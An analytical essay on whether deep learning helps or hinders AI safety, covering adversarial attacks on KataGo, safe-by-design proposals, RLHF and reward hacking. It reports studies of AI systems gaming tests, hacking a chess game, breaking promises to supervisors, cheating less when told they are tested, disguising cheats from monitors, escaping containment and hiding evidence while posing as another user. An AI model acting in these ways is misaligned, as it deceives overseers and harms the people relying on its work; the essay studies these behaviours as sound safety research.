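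KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. One repeatedly used new attackers to look for weaknesses and trained KataGo against them. The other replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. The repairs helped against attacks the defenders had already seen, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions in more than three-quarters of games. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the original one.

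This is the critics' strongest evidence on reliability. Go has fixed rules and perfect information, and KataGo learned it by playing millions of games against an opponent trying to win. If KataGo still has a blind spot that people can exploit and engineers cannot remove, a general assistant that reads strangers' emails is much harder to make reliable. A transformer failed too, which suggests that the fault isn't specific to one network design.

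But the result weakens the case for two proposed remedies, narrow systems and hybrid systems. KataGo is about as narrow as a system can be, and that did not make it robust. It also combines its network with an explicit search through possible moves, which was Marcus's reason for counting AlphaGo as a hybrid.

### What scale improves

For language models, the closest thing to a controlled test is *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (2024). Nikolaus Howe, Ian McKenzie and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, up to about 12 billion parameters, on classification tasks such as recognising spam, then attacked them. Without training on attacks, larger models tended to be slightly more robust, though not on every task, and all the models remained easy to fool. Training on attacks improved robustness much more than using the same computation to make a model bigger. Larger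 models gained more from this training and coped better with kinds of attack it had not included.

Attackers can also use more computation. When the researchers increased the computation available to both sides, defenders kept up in some settings and fell behind in others. The models tested were small and did not generate reasoning before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, found that having reasoning models use more computation before answering reduced the success rate of many attacks, often to nearly zero, though some kinds still worked.

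Published defences have often been weaker than they looked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates near zero. Those earlier tests had mostly used fixed attacks, which a defender can learn to recognise.

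*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, asked more generally which safety measures improve as models get more capable. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation near 1 between the rankings means that the benchmark mostly measures general capability. A developer could then present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

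Scores on a well-known test of truthfulness had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Scores on tests of moral knowledge and fixed collections of tricky questions also followed capability closely, but resistance to attacks designed for the particular model did not. Knowledge useful for making weapons grew with capability, so on that measure the more capable models were less safe. These correlations don't prove that scale causes an improvement, because the companies with the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since greater truthfulness is welcome whatever causes it.

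Two measures of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, gave different results. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, tracked capability closely, while a purer measure of calibration error did not. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose two agents always state their true success rate, and one is right half the time and the other 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use for predictability, where 1 is perfect, they score 0.75 and 0.91. Some of the improvement in predictability that the group measured may therefore be due to better accuracy.

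*Safetywashing* also helps sort the examples that Marcus and others relied on in 2018 into two kinds. The irrelevant sentences that Jia and Liang added to reading passages resemble a fixed set of tricky questions, a kind of test that more capable models have largely overcome. But the turtle that software mistook for a rifle had a pattern that researchers had designed to fool image-recognition networks, and scaling alone has done little against attacks of that kind.

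## Would the neglected approaches be safer?

Deep-learning systems still fail when someone tries to fool them. That supports the diversion claim only if researchers have neglected something safer. The five main candidates are hybrid systems, planners with built-in guardrails, systems with mathematical guarantees, predictors without goals, and assistants that are unsure what people want. None has yet produced a general system built to be safe in the way its supporters intend, so most of the evidence concerns parts of a design or small test problems.

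### Rules that people can read

Suppose a hospital wants a system that never dispenses a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. In a hybrid system, that rule can be one line of code. A pharmacist can read it, and a program can check that it holds for every patient and every drug, including future ones. A neural network trained on a million prescriptions might behave the same way, but nobody could point to the weights responsible. If the hybrid makes a mistake, engineers can see from its records which rule it applied to which facts, so they know what to repair.

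The longest-running test of explicit rules is CYC, Doug Lenat's collection of common-sense knowledge. Lenat meant it to cure the brittleness of the expert systems of the time, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists and failed outside their speciality. His example was a program for diagnosing skin diseases that would conclude that a rusty car had measles, because it had rules about reddish spots but no rule that cars cannot fall ill.

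Lenat's staff eventually entered tens of millions of statements, but gaps remained. When the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of everyday questions, he found that CYC lacked some very basic facts. Some statements also contradicted each other, such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "vampires do not exist". The staff therefore divided the statements into contexts that only had to be internally consistent, but the system then had to determine which context applied. CYC found specialised uses, such as helping a hospital select patients for medical studies, but it never became the general foundation that Lenat had planned. When a fact was missing, CYC could fail to give an answer, which is at least safer for a pharmacist than receiving a guess.

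Neural networks can fill many of these gaps, but errors can enter where they supply the input to the rules. Rules apply to symbols, so a network first has to turn a scanned form or a camera image into symbols. Suppose the hospital handles 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of them for a drug the patient is allergic to, and the network that reads the records misses 2% of allergies. Two patients would get a dangerous drug, even though the system followed its rule for every prescription. KataGo's defeats were similar, since its search followed the rules of Go perfectly but its network misjudged the positions.

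*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model and build a symbolic summary of it at the same time. Verification software would check the summary, and the agent would detect and correct departures from its designers' specifications. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this, including learned models for which the error in the summary can be measured, but the full system is still a plan.

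*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes software that extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Marcus's network, which copied even numbers but failed on odd ones, could not have been proved correct in this way. The speaker called addition a toy example, and language models do many things that nobody could specify as exactly.

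### Guardrails in a planner

Developers usually make a language model safer by training it further, and that training can fail on inputs it did not cover. LeCun (2024), in slides for a lecture at Harvard, asked instead for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." His design is a planner. It starts from the current state of the world, s₀, and considers many possible sequences of actions a₁, …, aₙ. For each sequence, a world model f predicts the states that would follow, so that sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The planner then carries out the sequence with the lowest total cost, which in its simplest form is

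cost = T(s₁, …, sₙ) + Σ λₖ × Gₖ(s₁, …, sₙ)

T is the task cost, which is low when the job goes well. Each G is a guardrail cost, such as the expected number of people hurt, and λ is its weight. In LeCun's (2023) version, the guardrails are immutable, so a user could not talk the system out of them, as people sometimes do with chatbots.

Suppose a robot cart has to carry a box across a warehouse. T is the journey time in seconds, and the guardrail penalty is 1,000 times the probability of hitting someone. A worker is kneeling behind a pallet in the short aisle.

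| Plan | Time | Chance of hitting the worker | Cost with the worker in the model | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle at full speed | 20 | 30% | 320 | 20 |
| Short aisle, slowly | 30 | 2% | 50 | 30 |
| Long way round | 35 | 0% | 35 | 35 |

When the planner's model includes the worker, the cart takes the long way round. If the cameras miss the worker, the planner ranks the most dangerous plan best. Raising the weight from 1,000 to a million would not help, because the planner would multiply it by a predicted probability of zero.

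A model could represent 99.9% of a warehouse correctly and still omit a worker. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, likewise concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. Errors can enter through observations, memory, predictions or execution, and some persist when the system updates its model.

Searching more plans can make matters worse. Imagine 100 plans that all have a true cost of 50, and a world model whose estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will have an estimated cost of about 25. With 10,000 plans, that estimate falls to about 11, though the true cost is still 50. The planner favours plans whose costs the model underestimates, and a faster computer finds more of these errors because it can search more plans.

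Someone also has to write the guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two modules. One is hard-wired and computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a behavioural constraint. The other, called the critic, learns to predict the discomfort that the first will compute later. The hard-wired module therefore covers only the present, and the planner relies on learned predictions for everything after it. Even the hard-wired module has to detect harm in the model's abstract representation of a scene, which has no variable labelled "person". A trained network would probably have to do that job, and an attacker could fool it like any other trained network.

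LeCun's colleagues at Meta built a world model of the kind he wants, V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. It learned from over a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Robot arms could then use it to pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had not trained. This demonstrated planning with a learned world model, but it did not test guardrails that protect people. LeCun (2026) still presented the complete architecture as a long-term vision in April 2026.

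### Proofs about a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI needs more than testing. They cite the history of bridge building, in which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check what it does.

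The proposal ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give. A trained black-box simulator, which is roughly what V-JEPA 2 is, ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still.

This approach can account for the missing worker. Instead of predicting where people are, the world model can include every position where the sensors do not rule out a person, and the verifier must show that a plan is safe for all of them. The cart would then move very slowly or take a longer route whenever a pallet was big enough to hide someone, so warehouse owners would lose time in exchange for the guarantee.

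Critics reply that a proof applies only to the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would still have to convince everyone that the model matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that shows how good the match must be. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

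(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps in a day. For this bound to guarantee a 99% chance of a safe day, ε must be no more than about one in 86 million. Confirming that by testing would take roughly 300 days of continuous, error-free running in unchanging conditions. A model that is good enough for a minute of operation may therefore be inadequate for a year, although the actual chance of safety may be higher than the bound because many model errors are harmless.

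*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, compares the proposal with existing practice. Engineers used verification software on the code that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. According to the essay, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless is even less feasible. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

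A reader of the essay objected that its target was too ambitious, arguing that nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain known pathogens. This is convincing for known pathogens, because the proof would concern only strings of letters, but the proof would not protect against a pathogen that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not justify calling the result a guarantee.

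The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to pay for specialised AI systems that would work within such a framework. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he dropped that part because commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to have the necessary abilities soon.

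In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open-source tools that help AI agents produce proofs. The programme also stopped relying on an early international agreement to release powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Its first area of application is cybersecurity, where the best demonstration so far has come from conventional software. In a DARPA programme, components with proofs of correctness, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

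This history complicates the diversion claim. Commercial models now do much of the proof writing that used to limit formal verification to small systems, even though formal verification is the kind of careful, unfashionable work that commerce is supposed to deprive of resources. People still have to check the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann notes that the need for trust becomes concentrated there.

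### A predictor without goals

In 2019, Bengio hoped to repair deep learning from within, but he now thinks the main danger comes from training machines to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropists.

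Bengio's group traces unwanted goals to two features of ordinary training. A language model learns to imitate people, who have goals of their own, and developers then reward it for answers that people like. The Scientist AI would avoid the first through *contextualisation*, which means attaching a source to every claim in the training data. If someone filled the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model would become more likely to repeat it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposed system would receive only the information that certain people had written the sentence. It would learn about those people, and would estimate separately whether the Earth is flat.

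The remedy for the second feature is *consequence invariance*. Training would reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happened after somebody used its answers. This would remove the incentive to learn how to influence events. By contrast, an election forecaster trained on whether its published forecasts came true could learn to publish forecasts that swing the vote.

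The predictor would also serve as its own guardrail. Let p be its estimate of the probability of harm if it releases an answer, and q its estimate if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer when

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

for some threshold α. If silence carries a risk of one in 10,000 and the answer raises it to one in 1,000, the difference is 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block the answer. The same threshold would allow an answer that raised the risk from 10% to 20%, where the difference is only 0.8. Whoever sets α has to decide whether that is acceptable.

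Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They show that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that do equally well on the training objective. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If serious harm took 30 such errors, each with an even chance, R would be about one in a billion. If C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most about one in a million.

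The numbers are invented, and C is the one in doubt. Training routinely finds extremely rare networks. It can find one that translates French, for example, because the objective rewards translation. The safety case therefore depends on the objective not favouring dangerous predictors over harmless ones of equal accuracy. Consequence invariance makes that plausible, but an accidental link between danger and something training favours would raise C, and nobody has measured C in a full-scale system. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

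The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or agents that use the predictor. Bengio and colleagues have not completed an algorithm for contextualisation. Fornasiere and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure accurate answers about what would happen if the system made a different prediction.

The system might still become unsafe when people use it to choose actions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a trivial loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent. A company could ask the predictor to estimate the profit from each of a thousand plans and have a ten-line program carry out the best one. The company's system would then have a goal, even though the predictor had none. It would amount to LeCun's planner, with the Scientist AI as the world model and its estimates of harm as the guardrail. This system might well be safer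 than most planners, since the predictor is trained to give cautious, well-calibrated probabilities. But a search through many plans tends to pick out those whose harm the predictor underestimates, and the safety case does not cover honest mistakes.

Bengio told Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agents among LawZero's current research, so such an agent is still a proposal. Critics doubt that the method would be as reliable in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

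### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would let machines act but keep them uncertain about their goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one reward, and only the person knows what it depends on. The machine has to learn this from what the person says and does.

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept being stopped. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner would be pleased, worth +10, and a 30% chance that the papers matter, worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, and the owner always answers correctly, it gets the +10 whenever that is right and avoids the −20, for an expected value of +7. In general, if U is the value of an action to the person,

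E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so asking a perfectly informed person never does worse than deciding alone, as long as asking costs nothing.

Real owners make mistakes. If this one gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking would still be worth 4.4, but if half the answers were wrong, it would be worth 0.5 and the robot would do better to go ahead without asking. The robot's willingness to be stopped therefore depends on its estimate of the owner's judgement. A robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would also gain nothing by asking. If its designers never considered that people keep old letters, it could be certain and wrong, as the warehouse planner was about its empty aisle.

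Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on very small problems, such as helping someone collect lemons on a grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied them to a version of the building game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant combines a search through possible actions with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and goals. In a trial with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is the best demonstration of the idea so far, but it is a weak test of safety because mistakes in the game do little harm.

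Theory suggests that the general problem is hard. Ideally, the person would choose actions that make the goal obvious, and the machine would interpret them with this in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning this way is too slow for a machine to do while it works, and gives an exact solution only for cases where one step can settle the machine's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game that guarantee, over the long run, a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable reward. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless fast randomised methods exist for every problem in NP, which nobody has ruled out. A safety argument has to cover the worst cases, even though typical ones may be much easier.

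### Alternatives to what?

Most of these proposals are not alternatives to deep learning.

| Approach | Role of deep learning | Demonstrated | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic systems | None | Specialised uses of CYC | General common sense |
| Hybrid systems | Perception, and often writing the rules | Solving puzzles and proving theorems | Rules that cover harm in open-ended settings |
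| LeCun's planner | Learns the world model | Robot arms that move objects | Guardrails that protect people |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Often supplies the system under test, and increasingly the proofs | Secure conventional software | Guarantees for a general AI system |
| Scientist AI | Estimates the probabilities | No complete system | The full predictor, and an agent built on it |
| Assistance games | Predicts the person's actions and goals | A building assistant in Minecraft | A general assistant |

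Only the purely symbolic systems use no neural networks, and they have the weakest record on general tasks. The others mainly reject the standard training method of imitating human text and then rewarding answers or actions that score well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from how developers train leading models. The diversion claim is therefore more plausible as a complaint about one way of training neural networks than about neural networks in general, which is close to what Sutskever said about scaling.

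Funding sources give that narrower complaint some support. Philanthropists paid for LawZero's launch, LawZero has since announced a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany, and British public money funds Safeguarded AI. Companies have also supported some of this work, although a predictor that does not act is hard to sell to customers who want an agent. The chipmaker NVIDIA gave LawZero computing resources (LawZero, 2026), and Meta paid for V-JEPA 2.

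### A capable planner with a bad goal

The warehouse cart was dangerous because its world model left out a person, and with a better model it would have taken the longer route. Bad goals are a different problem. Suppose a hospital tells a planner to minimise the average wait in its emergency department. A weak planner finds a better rota and cuts the wait from 60 minutes to 50. A stronger one also finds that the average falls to 20 if the hospital sends its most complicated cases elsewhere. It may correctly predict that some of those patients will die on the way, but its objective does not count their deaths. Improving the world model would only make the planner better at finding such plans.

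Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a small ambiguity in an instruction can have disastrous effects when a system has enough computing power to exploit it. The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 had more to do with this than with a lack of skill. Bengio's September post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Escaping takes considerable competence, and a more dependable agent with the same aim would have escaped more often.

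Marcus counts both values and reliability among the requirements for trust. His hybrids could enforce a value once somebody had written it as a rule, but they offer no special way of deciding which rules to write. In assistance games, the AI tries to learn people's values, while the Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own. These two proposals address bad goals most directly, and both rely on neural networks.

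## How the dominant method shapes alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. For most of the field's history, no machine was capable enough for a bad goal to matter much, so researchers reasoned about hypothetical machines. Once companies built language models that researchers could experiment on, alignment became largely the study of those models. If language models are the right kind of AI, this shift has given safety researchers several years of practice on the systems that matter; otherwise, they have followed the industry in the wrong direction.

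### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, argued that alignment researchers should work on existing AI methods. He called general AI *prosaic* if people could build it without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that they would build it at more than 10%, but still thought it should be the largest focus of alignment research. Researchers could start at once, he argued, because they could write down roughly how such a system would work, and if general AI did need new ideas, it would probably still use many existing techniques.

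Christiano also responded to people who preferred to wait until they knew the details. If researchers bet on the most likely version of the details, which has a probability p of being right, and their work is worthless if they are wrong, then an hour of work now is worth p times as much as an hour later. Waiting therefore makes each hour at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is 25%. Researchers lose that gain if the AI arrives before they stop waiting.

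Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought instead that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. In their work on *agent foundations*, they studied mathematical questions about anything that pursues a goal, whatever its design. These included how an agent should reason about statements it has not had time to prove, and what goal would leave it willing to be switched off.

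MIRI's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the second problem with an example from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket always raises its expected score a little, and it keeps pouring until it floods the workshop. It also has a reason to resist being switched off. To remove that reason, the designers might also award 1 point if Mickey presses a switch and the broom stops. But if the broom expects to fill the cauldron 90% of the time and could provoke Mickey into pressing the switch 99% of the time, provoking him has the higher expected score. The designers want a broom that stops when the switch is pressed but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. MIRI's researchers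 tried several formulas for this and found flaws in them.

The two camps overlapped. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* granted that future general AI might share many qualities with the machine learning of 2016. But in MIRI's agenda for such systems, Taylor and colleagues (2016) required that a solution still work on systems far more capable than any that then existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing a fact it could discover.

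Christiano turned out to be right about the method. The general systems of 2026 came from scaling up and adding to known techniques, and MIRI's mathematics has had little visible influence on how developers train them. This doesn't show that he was right about feasibility, on which he and MIRI disagreed more sharply.

### Stating values in words

The broom's designers had to express everything they cared about in a formula. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about floods and can explain what is wrong with the broom's plan when asked. Developers can therefore describe what they want in ordinary language. MIRI's worry still applies in a different form, because a system can know what people want without that knowledge controlling what it does.

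Developers try to connect the two by training the model on human feedback. A common version has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives two answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the better one.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices.
4. The first model practises on further requests, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores more likely.

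In the third step, the predicted chance that people choose answer A over answer B is usually

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points more, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has time to read, but it also copies the raters' weaknesses. If raters tend to prefer flattery, flattering answers get high scores, and the fourth step makes the language model more flattering.

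Written principles can replace much of the rating. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then chooses which of two answers better follows the principles, and developers use these choices to train the reward model. Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is impossible with a network's weights. But training on principles gives a model only a tendency to follow them, whereas software enforces the hospital's rule about allergies for every patient.

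Language models have also helped alignment researchers by writing out much of their reasoning before they answer, which AlphaGo did not do. A monitor can read this reasoning and look for signs of a bad plan.

Deep-learning systems also allow researchers to run alignment experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to repair ten known faults, including deception and flattery, by inventing new training methods. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and measured the result. The best methods reduced all ten faults significantly and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Nobody could have run this study on the hypothetical systems of 2016.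 However, all ten faults already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from problems that are hard to supervise, where people cannot reliably tell whether a repair has worked.

### When a faulty test pays better than the task

The argument that language models have hurt alignment starts with the fact that developers train behaviour into them instead of specifying it. Training on human feedback was at least a direct attempt to reward what people want. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning became central between 2024 and 2026. In much of this training, a program scores the answers, for example by running tests on the model's code. Flattery doesn't raise the score, but the program rewards any answer that passes, even one that isn't what people want.

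*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) described the danger of reward hacking, also called reward gaming, before modern language models existed. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could simply stop looking.

Suppose a developer asks a model to make a slow program faster. The test runs the new program on five inputs, compares its output with the correct answers, and checks the time. A pass earns a reward of 1. If the model tries to make a real improvement, it succeeds 30% of the time. It can also write a program that stores the five answers and returns them instantly, which passes 95% of the time but is useless for any other input.

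| Strategy | Average reward | Average reward with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the program | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Store the answers openly | 0.95 | −0.61 |
| Disguise the stored answers | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The last column adds a monitor that replaces the reward with −1 whenever it catches a cheat. It catches 80% of open cheats and 20% of disguised ones.

In a simple model of learning, each round of training multiplies the odds of one strategy against another by e^d, where d is the difference in their average rewards. Without the monitor, cheating has an advantage of 0.65, so its odds nearly double each round. If the model starts by cheating openly on 1% of its attempts, it cheats on about half of them after 7 rounds and on 99% after 14. The monitor's penalty eliminates open cheating, but if the model starts with a disguised cheat on one attempt in a thousand, it still uses the disguised cheat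 on half of its attempts after about 27 rounds.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) describes this risk and proposes a way around it. When a monitor detects a cheat, the method lets the model learn from it but confines the learning to a separate set of weights, which the researchers delete after training. The method also prevented some cheats that the monitor had missed, though they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

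A model benefits from cheating only when solving the task honestly is harder. If the model could improve the program on 95% of its attempts, it would gain nothing by storing answers. More capable models should therefore cheat less on any given task, but developers keep giving them harder tasks.

### Measuring what a model is after

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat honestly. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

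The numbers don't show what the model was aiming for, since it could have taken "win" as permission to use any means. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one that tries to please its grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

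| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can change a model's goals as well as its capabilities. The versions tested came from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, so a released model might do much better. The trend also varied across evaluations.

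The same study compared an open model from OpenAI with a version that researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. Cheating learned in one setting can also spread to others. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety-research code in 12% of trials, although nobody had trained it to. They largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The remedy is a sentence of English, so it is also evidence that language models help.

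Released models now differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a December test of 25 scenarios by the safety company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. As with guessing, the rate seems to depend heavily on the developer.

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study done in a couple of days, the researcher added a line to one task saying it was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the other tasks. In some runs, though, it misreported the numbers its solution used, and its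 reports looked so honest that the researcher at first blamed the grading software.

Researchers can now see more of these models' internal workings, which helps somewhat. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal inside models accompanies cheating, and that simple detectors can pick it up as it happens. These detectors don't depend on what the model writes. But if developers penalised a model whenever the detector fired, they could end up training it to cheat without producing the signal, just as penalising the cheats a monitor catches favours disguised ones.

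### Christiano's warning

Christiano later led alignment at OpenAI, where he helped invent training from human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

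Part of the reason is reward gaming. Field (2026), in *Sock puppets*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called human feedback a temporary fix because it gives a system an incentive to score well rather than to help people. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent published malicious code to complete its assignment. The agent hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and posed as a user under a second identity to argue that its request was reasonable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately run without its cyber safeguards, but still attributes the incident partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

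Christiano gave more detail a few days later in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants more time rather than a different kind of AI. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks the companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now".

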